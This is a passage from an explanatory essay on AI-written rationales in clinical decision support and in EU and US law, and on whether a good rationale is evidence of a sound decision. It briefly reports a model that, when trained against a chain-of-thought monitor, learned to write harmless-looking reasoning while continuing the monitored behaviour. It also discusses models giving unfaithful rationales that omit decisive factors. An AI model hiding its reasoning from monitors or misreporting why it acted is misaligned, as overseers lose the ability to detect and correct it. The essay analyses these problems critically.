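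The physicians' confidence matched their accuracy much better with the written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). This is useful because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can order another test or ask a colleague. Among the public, however, written explanations of wrong predictions weakened the match between confidence and accuracy.

### Experiments with other explanations

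Some experiments find that explanations improve decisions. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions using an AI system that showed either its prediction alone or its prediction with a heat map. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on images with and without lesions, was 79.1% without the heat map and 83.8% with it. Both groups detected 90.4% of the lesions, so the gain probably came from fewer false alarms.

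*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that explanations did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy beyond the improvement from the AI's predictions alone. A later experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), did find a gain, from 79.9% to 82.7% among 76 dermatologists, though 20 of them did worse with the explanations.

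Two smaller studies found that explanations had little effect. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Seeing the AI's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations lowered it to 14.3 days, but this further drop may be due to chance. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), a study of genetic syndromes, clinicians' performance fell when the AI was wrong, by 0.205 with explanations and 0.213 without them.

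### What it costs to check a reason

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that the results vary so much because an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) adds, based on earlier experiments, that people verify only when the effort is low enough. On this account, a rationale helps if checking it takes less effort than redoing the task and if the error shows in the text.

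The factors of 8,633 meet both conditions. A heat map on a chest X-ray comes close, because the radiologist can look at the coloured spot and decide whether a lesion is there. A written explanation that a mole has an irregular border is harder to use, because judging the border takes much of the diagnostic skill that dermatologists have and most people lack.

Sánchez uses the same idea to explain a trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on difficult diagnostic cases, but physicians who could consult it scored 76%, about the same as the 74% scored by those who could not. In open-ended diagnosis, checking the model's conclusion may take nearly as much reasoning as reaching one's own, so physicians cannot easily tell when to accept it. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis because the trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little. The radiology results fit the hypothesis only loosely,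 because radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw step-by-step reasons as when they saw a single diagnosis, even though the reasons should have been easier to check.

People may also miss an error that is visible in the written reasons. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an experiment outside medicine, participants read chains of thought that contained errors. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion. Those who agreed and trusted more detected fewer errors. This is a correlation, so trust may have made people careless, or people who missed the errors may have had no reason to distrust the model. Participants seldom noticed a missing step, perhaps because readers fill it in themselves.

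### Checking the three reasons for discharge

In the chest-pain case, the clinician's chance of catching an error depends on what has gone wrong:

| What is wrong | Does it show in the three reasons? | How she could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The troponin is raised, and the assistant misread it | Yes, as a false statement | Open the laboratory result |
| Someone left out the points for age in the risk score | Yes, as a false statement | Add up the points |
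| The pain began an hour before the blood test | No | Ask the patient |
| The remark about anxiety tipped the advice | No | Assess the patient afresh |

The rationale is valuable for the first two errors because she can look up the findings it cites, which takes far less time than a full assessment. It helps a little with the timing of the pain, because a doctor who reads "normal troponin" may remember to ask when the pain began.

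It doesn't help her with the remark, and finding all three reasons correct would probably make her more confident in the discharge. A fresh assessment might show her that the advice was wrong, but then she would have done the whole task herself.

What an AI system leaves out can also affect readers. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and its test cases contained unusually many errors. But the assistant's failure to mention the patient's anxiety, or when the pain began, could similarly make a doctor less likely to think about it.

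### Ways of presenting advice

Many designers propose asking for the reader's own judgment before showing the advice. Xu and colleagues tried both orders. When participants saw the AI's prediction first, more of them ended up right only in the cases where the AI was right, and among physicians who read written explanations this share rose by 19 percentage points. Final accuracy, however, was about the same in either order. (The comparison is uneven, because participants who saw the prediction first made their final decision with it hidden.)

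Judging first did not always keep physicians who used the dermatology assistant with cited sources from giving up right answers. Chanda and colleagues report that after seeing the assistant's answers, the physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Asking for a judgment first may also make suggestions less helpful. Spitzer and colleagues cite a trial in which early suggestions improved general practitioners' accuracy, but suggestions given after the doctors had formed a hypothesis did little.

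Another proposal is to show the evidence for and against each option. Xu and colleagues suggest something similar for clinicians who disagree with the AI, such as displaying the features that conflict with its prediction, but they did not test it. The closest design in these experiments was GPT-4's ranked list, which justified each diagnosis but gave no objections, so we can conclude little from its poor result about a display that includes both.

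Training readers is unlikely to be enough either. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI worked through six cases. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the model's unaltered suggestions. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

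Other designs try to make checking easier. Chanda and colleagues recommend testing systems that warn the reader when a search found only weak sources and show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) has the model write its reasoning for the user, who can mark the step that looks wrong and send it back. Its experiment measures how often people correctly judge whether an answer is right, and how often their feedback leads the model to correct itself. Both measure usefulness better than asking people how much they trust the system.

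Before the chest-pain assistant shows its advice, the hospital could ask the clinician to enter when the pain began and how she would describe it. The screen could also list the parts of the record that the three reasons do not mention. She would then see "seems anxious" beside a recommendation to discharge and have reason to examine the patient again.

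## What the law requires: logs, information and reasons

The law determines part of what a hospital must record, disclose and explain when it uses AI. Legislators and courts use words such as "explanation" and "reasons" to mean different things. Depending on the rule, they may require a record of events, information about the system, a true account of what caused a decision, or a justification for it. A generated rationale can help meet some of these requirements, but it seldom satisfies one by itself.

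### Logs, instructions and oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it professionally. In the chest-pain case, the supplier is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

| Article | Main requirement | What it demands | Could a generated rationale satisfy it? |
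|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically record events throughout its life | A record | No |
| 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer keep the logs they control for at least six months | A record | No |
| 13 | The provider supplies instructions that cover purpose, accuracy and known risks | Openness | No |
| 14 | The people who oversee the system can interpret its output, override it and stop it | Openness and control | Only as an aid to interpretation |

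Article 12 lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the log must cover events that help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. A supplier could argue that these events do not include the nurse's exact words, and the safety investigator would then be unable to answer her main question from a lawful log.

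Articles 19 and 26 require logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. That minimum easily covers a patient who comes back after two days, but the log may be gone by the time a patient sues two years later. A hospital therefore has good reason to keep logs longer where data protection law allows.

Article 13 requires the instructions to state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain the system's output, but only "where applicable", so a provider does not have to build them. A paragraph of reasons under each recommendation does not meet Article 13, because it contains no error rates.

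Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing the system be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A rationale may help them interpret the output, but the experiments on human review give little reason to treat it as a sufficient safeguard.

### Which medical systems the Act covers, and from when

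An AI system can be high-risk under the Act for either of two reasons. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under this second route if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and an outside body must assess the product. Software that informs diagnosis usually needs such an assessment, so the chest-pain assistant would very probably be high-risk as a medical device.

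These duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and in August 2027 for products under the Annex I laws, but legislators postponed both dates. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for systems under the Annex I product laws. The National Law Review counts medical devices in the second group. A hospital therefore has no duty under Article 26 in December 2026 to keep the assistant's logs, although medical-records law may require it to keep some of the same information.

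Article 111 exempts many systems that were on the market before the relevant date from the rules until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarifies who benefits from the exemption. Suppliers often revise their language models, so they may find it hard to decide when a revision counts as a significant change.

### A phone contract and an explanation that did not fit

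The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on what this means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union.

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified by the Court as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. When CK asked how the agency had assessed her, it said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also disclosed a score indicating very good credit standing. The Viennese court that heard her case saw clear signs that this information was false, since the assessment behind the refusal had reached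 the opposite result.

That court appointed an expert, who listed what CK would need: her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. The Viennese court reasoned that the right would be useless without some means of checking, because a company could provide incorrect information.

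The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the agency had used. If the actual assessment differed from the one the agency had described, the agency had to explain the difference.

The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. Neither a convincing argument for refusing CK nor a description of how credit scores usually work would meet that requirement. The Court also held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. But a formula alone would not be enough, nor would a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. By the same reasoning, sending a customer ten pages of raw chain of thought would not satisfy Article 15, even if every line were faithful.

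The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. Suppose a lender requires 50 points. An applicant has 20 for payment history, 14 for income and 10 for one year at his address, for a total of 44. Five years at his address would have earned him 18 points instead of 10, raising his total to 52. The lender can then write, "If you had lived at your address for five years, we would have accepted you." This explanation is short and true, and anyone with the scoring program can check it.

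A language model could write that sentence from the program's figures. If a language model had made the decision itself, the lender could not rely on the model's explanation of what would have changed it. The lender would have to change the address history and run the case again, several times if the answers varied. If no single change reversed the refusal, the lender would have to try combinations.

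The Court did not adopt the expert's list or give CK a general right to everything she would need to check the explanation herself. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow this. The judgment creates a difficulty for a lender that rents a language model, because the lender must explain its decisions even if only the supplier can inspect the model.

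The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in August 2026 that they were still under negotiation.

### When a person makes the final decision

This right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The chest-pain patient probably cannot use it, because a doctor decided on the discharge. But the right can still apply when a person is involved. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. If doctors signed the assistant's recommendations within seconds and without examining anyone, a patient could argue that the decision was in effect automated. If that argument succeeded, the decision itself might be unlawful,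 because the GDPR allows solely automated decisions based on health data only in narrow circumstances.

Article 86 of the AI Act, as amended, lets a person ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, which AlgoSoc reads as giving precedence to the GDPR right.

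Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, apart from those for critical infrastructure. It does not cover an AI system merely because the system is a medical device, so a patient whose scan was read by an AI device has no right under Article 86 to learn what part the device played. Annex III does include some uses in health care, such as deciding whether people qualify for public health services and triaging emergency patients. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the chest-pain assistant counts as triage, since it advises on whether a patient can leave but does not put waiting patients in order of urgency.

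The right's starting date is also open to argument. The postponed duties are in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, while Article 86 is in a later chapter that originally applied from August 2026. Someone refused a benefit today could claim that the right already exists. The agency could reply that the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Records can show the part the system played: whether the official saw a score, when she saw it, and whether she departed from it. The main elements are the grounds on which she acted. A generated rationale could help her write down those grounds if they really were hers, but it could not establish the part the system played. Article 86 does not clearly require the deployer to explain why the system produced its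 output, which makes it weaker on this point than the GDPR right. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the consumer organisation BEUC, argues for a demanding reading, in which the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. To do that, an applicant would often need to know why the system scored him as it did.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

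In the United States, a lender who refuses an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The duty applies whether the decision came from a loan officer, a points score or a language model.

According to the official interpretation of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The reasons also need not be persuasive. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must state it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

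Lenders often use a sample form that lists common reasons for refusal. Under Appendix C of the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, ticking the closest reason is not enough if the lender used a different factor. A lender that looks only at references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". A language model that drafts refusal letters could easily use "insufficient credit references" because it is the more familiar phrase.

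Even a rule about actual factors leaves some choice. When a points score has many items, the lender has to decide which ones were the principal reasons. The official interpretation accepts two methods. One compares the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, and the other compares them with the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 55:

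| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 24 | 34 |
| Debt compared with income | 12 | 20 | 21 |
| Time in current job | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Total | 38 | 56 | 65 |

The applicant falls furthest short on debt (8 points) and time in his job (6 points) by the first method, and on payment history (14 points) and debt (9 points) by the second. A lender that gives two reasons could lawfully send either pair. Both pairs are true, but they would lead the applicant to work on different things before he applies again.

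If a score like this made the decision, a language model could write the notice, provided that a program selects the factors and someone checks the letter against them. If a language model made the decision, its own list of reasons would not be enough. In hint tests, models often omitted a factor that had changed their answer, so a lender that passed on such a list might leave out a principal reason. The lender would need to test which inputs affected the model's decisions, and even then it might struggle to identify which ones affected the decision on a particular applicant.

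### The withdrawn guidance on AI and credit

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that a lender has the same duty even if its algorithm is too complex to understand. In a later circular, published in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024), it told lenders that use AI not to rely on the sample checklist when the listed reasons do not match the actual ones. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

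The withdrawal did not change lenders' duties. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* explains that circulars are statements of policy and impose no legal requirements on outsiders. The requirement to describe the actual factors comes from the regulation and its official interpretation. The NCLC, a centre for consumer lawyers, argues that companies that ignore the law still risk private lawsuits and that lawyers can still cite the old guidance for its reasoning. However, the bureau no longer endorses that guidance, which probably makes federal enforcement less likely. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes the bureau as saying that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final".

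The bureau also amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* describes changes to the rules on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, but none to those on refusal notices. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, a trade column by Liput (2026), describes a circular on AI from May 2026. No such circular appears in CFPB's *Recent updates*, although that list may not include circulars, so lenders should find the document itself before relying on the column.

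### The FDA and the basis of a recommendation

Under US law, whether medical software counts as a device can depend on whether its users can review the reasons for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but in 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decision. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations.

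The current guidance on these criteria is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is nonbinding and dates from 29 January. For the last criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the inputs the software needs, and how to obtain them
- a plain-language account of its method, the data behind it and the results of its validation
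- relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected values

Most of this either describes the system or gives doctors what they need to judge whether a recommendation is justified. The FDA also wants some account of what caused the recommendation. In one of its examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion partly because the doctor cannot find out which key variables influenced the suggestions.

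A generated rationale could show how a patient's findings match a guideline, which the FDA considers helpful, but it could not replace the validation results. If it left out an input that influenced the advice, it would also mislead the doctor about the basis for that advice, which she is supposed to review.

Even a perfect rationale would not exempt the chest-pain assistant. The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the last criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations and because people rely more on automated suggestions under time pressure. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that uses ECG reports and cardiac enzyme results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. An assistant that uses the same kind of findings to decide who is *not* having a heart attack would very likely be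 a device too.

The FDA treats less urgent predictions more leniently. It does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease or stroke from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, if the software meets the other criteria. It does intend to oversee the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

### Why US courts reject reasons an agency gives later

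Courts worked out how to treat written reasons long before AI, in cases about human officials. The central rule in US administrative law comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering how to reorganise a utility company, some of the company's managers bought its preferred shares. The SEC refused to let them convert those shares into shares in the new company. It found no fraud but held that earlier court decisions on managers' duties required the refusal.

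The Supreme Court disagreed with the SEC about those decisions. In court, the SEC also defended its order by citing its experience with such reorganisations. The Court refused to consider this ground because the SEC had not relied on it when making the order. A court must judge an agency's action by the grounds on which the agency acted.

An appeal court can usually uphold a lower court's correct result even if the lower court gave the wrong reason. To explain why agency decisions are treated differently, the Supreme Court compared an agency to a jury, since appeal judges cannot supply a verdict that a jury never reached. Similarly, Congress gave the SEC the power to make certain policy judgments, and neither the judges nor the SEC's lawyers could make one on its behalf.

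The SEC reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time based on its experience and the statute. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. An agency can therefore keep its original result, but it has to decide again on the new ground.

The Court gave further reasons for the rule in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), a case about ending a programme that protected some young immigrants from deportation. If agencies could keep changing their reasons, people challenging a decision would have to respond to each new one. The public can also be more confident that reasons given at the time of the decision are not just a defence prepared for court. An agency may later explain its original reasoning more fully, but it must make a new decision if it wants to rely on new reasons.

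Suppose a federal agency's AI assistant recommends refusing a disability benefit, and the examiner agrees because the applicant's medical records are too old. The applicant sues. The agency's lawyers put the file into the assistant again, and it writes a stronger reason, that the applicant could do a desk job. Under *Chenery*, the court could not uphold the refusal on that ground, even if it is correct. The agency would have to reopen the case, and the examiner would have to consider whether the applicant could do a desk job.

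The lawyers might instead ask the assistant to expand on the original reason. The law allows this, but the assistant has no memory of what the examiner thought, so it would write a new argument on the same subject. Only the examiner's own evidence, or her notes from the time, could connect that argument with her decision.

### The contrived reason in the census case

Even a reason that an agency gives on time can be too convenient to trust. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask whether people were citizens. The Department of Justice had requested the question, and Ross said the answers would help the department enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

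But internal emails and testimony showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office in 2017, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. They approached the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office before the Department of Justice agreed. The Justice Department then declined to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data.

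In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a majority of the Supreme Court held that the evidence before Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross could support adding a citizenship question to the census. A different majority still rejected his decision because the stated reason appeared to be contrived. In the terms used for AI rationales, the reason was plausible but unfaithful, meaning that it did not match how the decision was made.

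The Court set a demanding standard for such findings. Judges normally accept an official's stated reasons and inquire into the official's thinking only when there is strong evidence of bad faith. They also do not reject a stated reason merely because the official had unstated ones too. Administrative law is less strict here than the credit rules, which prohibit a lender from leaving out a principal reason.

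The census case suggests that a rationale can be unacceptable even if an assistant produced it before the decision. Suppose the managers of the benefits agency want more refusals and instruct the assistant to recommend refusal and find medical grounds for it. The examiner receives the grounds before she signs, and the letter to the applicant repeats them. The timing satisfies *Chenery*, but a court that saw the instructions could find the reasons contrived. The court would see those instructions only if the agency had kept a record of the system configuration, just as the emails were needed to reveal how the census question came about.

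The legal position would be less clear if nobody had given such instructions and the assistant had left out something that influenced its recommendation. The examiner might honestly have relied on the medical grounds, and her reasons are the ones that matter in law, not the assistant's. If she had signed without reading the file, the applicant could argue that the medical grounds were not her reasons.

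### Writing reasons down after the decision

These rules differ on whether the reasons may be written after the decision. A company answers a GDPR request after the automated decision, and a US lender usually sends its notice after refusing the loan. In both cases the text may be written then, but it must describe what actually led to the decision. A language model may draft it from the records. If the model gives reasons that did not lead to the refusal, the lender's notice is unlawful, even if those reasons would have justified refusing the loan.

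*Chenery* binds federal agencies, so it would not govern a claim against a private hospital over the chest-pain discharge. In a negligence case, the court generally asks whether a reasonably careful doctor would have sent the patient home. An expert witness may therefore defend the discharge with reasons that nobody wrote down that night. But she would need to know what the doctor could have known at the time, including when the pain began, and she could not learn that from a rationale the assistant generates for the trial.

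## Whether a good rationale is evidence of a sound decision

The clinician in the chest-pain case has three well-written reasons for discharge and finds nothing wrong with them. She wants to know whether they should make her more confident in the process that led to the advice.

In this section, a process is *sound* if it relies on relevant considerations and gives them roughly the right weight. An assistant has a sound process if it discharges patients because of their test results, but not if it discharges them because a nurse thought they seemed anxious, even if they turn out to be healthy. A rationale is *good* if a competent reviewer finds no fault in it.

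### The argument for trusting a good rationale

The usual argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Sound processes tend to produce good rationales.
2. Unsound processes tend to produce worse ones.
3. Reviewers can tell the difference.
4. So a good rationale is a reason to trust the process behind it.

Teachers treat a good rationale as evidence of sound reasoning when they ask pupils to show their working. A pupil who copied the answer from a neighbour usually can't write out the steps, so correct steps are decent evidence that a pupil solved the problem herself. This inference works in the classroom because writing the steps takes much the same ability as finding the answer.

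The first premise is mostly true, but a sound process can produce a poor rationale. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a classic review of how people explain their own behaviour, repeats an example about memory. People asked for their mother's maiden name answer at once, but when asked how they came up with it, they can usually say only that it just came to them. The process works well, but the rationale gives no information about it. Models can also answer correctly and explain their answers badly. Physicians found flaws in GPT-4V's rationales for over a third of its correct answers to picture quizzes.

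The second premise is the weakest. A pupil who copied an answer doesn't know enough to justify it, but a language model can write the standard argument for almost any conclusion that has one. In the medical hint tests, models wrote short, fluent arguments for wrong answers that the researchers had planted.

A good rationale is still some evidence of a sound decision, but an unsound process is much easier to spot when it leads to a decision that the facts don't support. If the troponin is raised and the assistant recommends discharge because of the nurse's remark, its rationale must misreport the troponin, leave it out or explain it away, and a reviewer with the file open has a fair chance of noticing. If the troponin is normal, there are also respectable reasons for discharge, and the assistant can give those instead of mentioning the remark.

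On the third premise, reviewers can judge only what they are given. Radiologists were not noticeably better at rejecting GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when it gave step-by-step reasons than when it gave only a diagnosis. More time and better access to the file would help reviewers catch false statements, but not omissions such as the remark.

### How much a good rationale should change the reader's mind

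An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more likely. For a rationale that passes review, it is

likelihood ratio = P(pass | sound) / P(pass | unsound)

Multiplying the prior odds that the process was sound by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the observation is no evidence.

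Suppose that the assistant's process is sound in 80% of cases. Its rationale passes review in 95% of the sound cases and in 85% of the unsound ones. (These figures are invented.) The odds of soundness start at 4 to 1, and the likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.12. The new odds are about 4.47 to 1, which is a probability of 82%. The same calculation in numbers of patients may be easier to follow:

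| Result of review | Sound process | Unsound process | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 760 | 170 | 82% |
| Fail | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| All 1,000 patients | 800 | 200 | 80% |

A passing rationale raises the probability that the process was sound by less than two percentage points, while a failing one lowers it by 23. The effects differ because nearly all rationales pass whether or not the process was sound, but failures are three times as likely when it was unsound (15% compared with 5%).

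A clinician should therefore read the assistant's reasons to look for faults. A fault makes it less likely that the process was sound, but the process is probably still sound, so she should look into the case rather than automatically reverse the advice. If she finds no fault, she should be about as confident as she was before reading, because review catches only 30 of the 200 unsound cases in this example.

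Reading one good rationale after another should probably raise the reviewer's confidence less than she may expect. If the assistant were either sound in every case or unsound in every case, and each pass were independent of the others, ten passes would each multiply the odds of soundness by about 1.12 and together raise her confidence from 80% to 92%. But the passes are probably not independent. An assistant that writes well will produce rationales that pass whether or not its process is sound, so after the first few the reviewer is mostly confirming that it writes well.

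### Rationales written to please and rationales that can fail

These numbers depend on how the supplier produces the rationale. Suppose the assistant reaches its advice as before, but the supplier has it write two drafts of its reasons and shows whichever a reviewer would prefer. If the drafts pass or fail independently, the reader sees a bad rationale only when both drafts are bad, which happens in 0.05² = 0.25% of sound cases and 0.15² = 2.25% of unsound ones. The supplier could truthfully advertise that reviewers accept over 99% of its rationales, up from 93%. Yet a pass would raise the probability of a sound process only from 80% to 80.3%, and review would catch four or five of the 200 unsound cases instead of 30. Choosing between drafts would therefore improve the rationales but make them less informative about whether the process was sound.

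Training can do the same thing on a much larger scale. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which Baker and colleagues rewarded a model based partly on what a monitor found in its chain of thought. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing the behaviour the monitor was supposed to catch. Even if developers don't intend it, any training that rewards rationales because readers like them tends to raise the pass rate for unsound processes as well as sound ones.

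The opposite change is to require rationales that can be proved wrong. Suppose the assistant must give its reasons and also state what it would have advised if the troponin had been raised, if the pain had begun an hour before the blood test, and if the triage note had been blank. A program then reruns the case with each change. If the remark had swayed the assistant, it would probably still write that a blank note makes no difference, and the rerun would show that it does. Suppose that 90% of sound cases pass this test, with a few failing by chance, and that 30% of unsound cases pass.

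| How the rationale is produced | Pass if sound | Pass if unsound | Probability sound after a pass | Probability sound after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 95% | 85% | 82% | 57% |
| Better of two drafts | 99.75% | 97.75% | 80.3% | 31% |
| Predictions that a program tests | 90% | 30% | 92% | 36% |

Passing the test now provides useful evidence. Most of that evidence comes from the reruns, but the written rationale specifies what their results must be. The hospital should choose the questions, because an assistant that chose its own could ask only about changes that make no difference.

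A hospital could also replace some of the invented figures with measured ones. An engineer can use a hint test to produce unsound cases, in which she knows the advice changed because of a cue that should not have mattered. If she mixes the rationales from these cases with ordinary ones and gives them all to reviewers, the share of rationales from the unsound cases that pass estimates P(pass | unsound), at least for that kind of cue.

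### What written reasons are good for

This section has so far treated a rationale as evidence of a hidden process. The best argument for written reasons hardly depends on that, and people who stress unfaithfulness sometimes give this argument too little attention.

Written reasons give the reader specific claims to check. A clinician who sees only the word "discharge" can disagree with it, but she has no supporting claims to examine. If the assistant also gives its reasons, finding one false statement among them may be enough to overturn the advice, even if that statement played no part in how the assistant reached its recommendation.

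Giving a reason also commits a decision-maker to treating like cases alike. Suppose a benefits agency refuses an applicant because his medical records are over a year old. If it accepts someone else with records of the same age, the first applicant can ask what the difference was. An auditor who collects a few hundred decision letters with reasons can find inconsistencies that the outcomes alone would not reveal.

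A rationale gives the person affected something to contest. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues point out in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that nobody can appeal against a decision without knowing its basis. If an agency tells an applicant that his records are too old, he can send newer ones or show that the agency misread the date.

Reasons can support a decision even if they didn't cause it. Zerilli and colleagues describe judges who settle on a fair outcome first and then look for precedents that support it. If the precedents do support it, the judgment is good law, and the losing side can't overturn it by showing that the judge began with a hunch. Barez and colleagues describe a model that gets a diagnosis right by copying it from a similar case in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation is unfaithful, but it can help a doctor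 understand and verify the diagnosis.

The reasons in a refusal letter commit the agency that signs it, but not the language model that writes it. The model normally has no access to earlier letters when it writes a new one, so it can contradict them without any indication that it has done so. If the agency wants its assistant to be consistent, it has to turn the reasons into a rule, put that rule in the assistant's instructions or program, and check that the assistant follows it.

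### This patient and the next one

Within limits, reasons can support a decision regardless of what caused it. Mathematics is the clearest case. A valid proof establishes its theorem however the mathematician got the idea, because the proof contains all the support the theorem requires and no further fact can undo it.

Reasons for a discharge are easier to undermine. If the patient had the blood test too early, all three reasons are still true but no longer support sending her home. A writer who looks only for supporting facts will find some for most decisions. So the three reasons justify the discharge only if someone has checked that nothing else in the case undermines them. A cardiologist can check this without knowing what caused the advice, but her confidence then comes from her own review, with the rationale as a starting point.

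Even that settles only one case. Suppose a hospital tests two assistants on 100 patients, all with normal findings and described by the nurse as anxious. Both assistants recommend discharge and give the same three reasons every time, and the cardiologist always agrees. However, one relies on the findings and the other on the word "anxious". When the next patient is anxious and has a raised troponin, the first assistant recommends keeping her in hospital and the second recommends discharge.

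All 100 discharges were justified and the rationales were faultless, but the hospital could not have learned from them which assistant it was using. Whether a decision is sound depends on the facts of that case, while the reliability of the next one depends on what the assistant responds to, and here the findings and the remark always supported the same decision. Barez and colleagues similarly object to the view that plausible explanations are good enough, because such explanations could hide systematic errors that become apparent only when someone examines how the model computed its answers.

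In *Transparency As Design Publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019) criticise attempts to explain black-box algorithms by making individual decisions interpretable after the fact, because this can mislead the public about the normative features of a model. For example, a lender's model might favour customers who will pay the most interest, while each refusal letter cites a respectable reason. An applicant could then have good grounds to object to the model even if she found nothing wrong with her own letter.

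### How people explain their own choices

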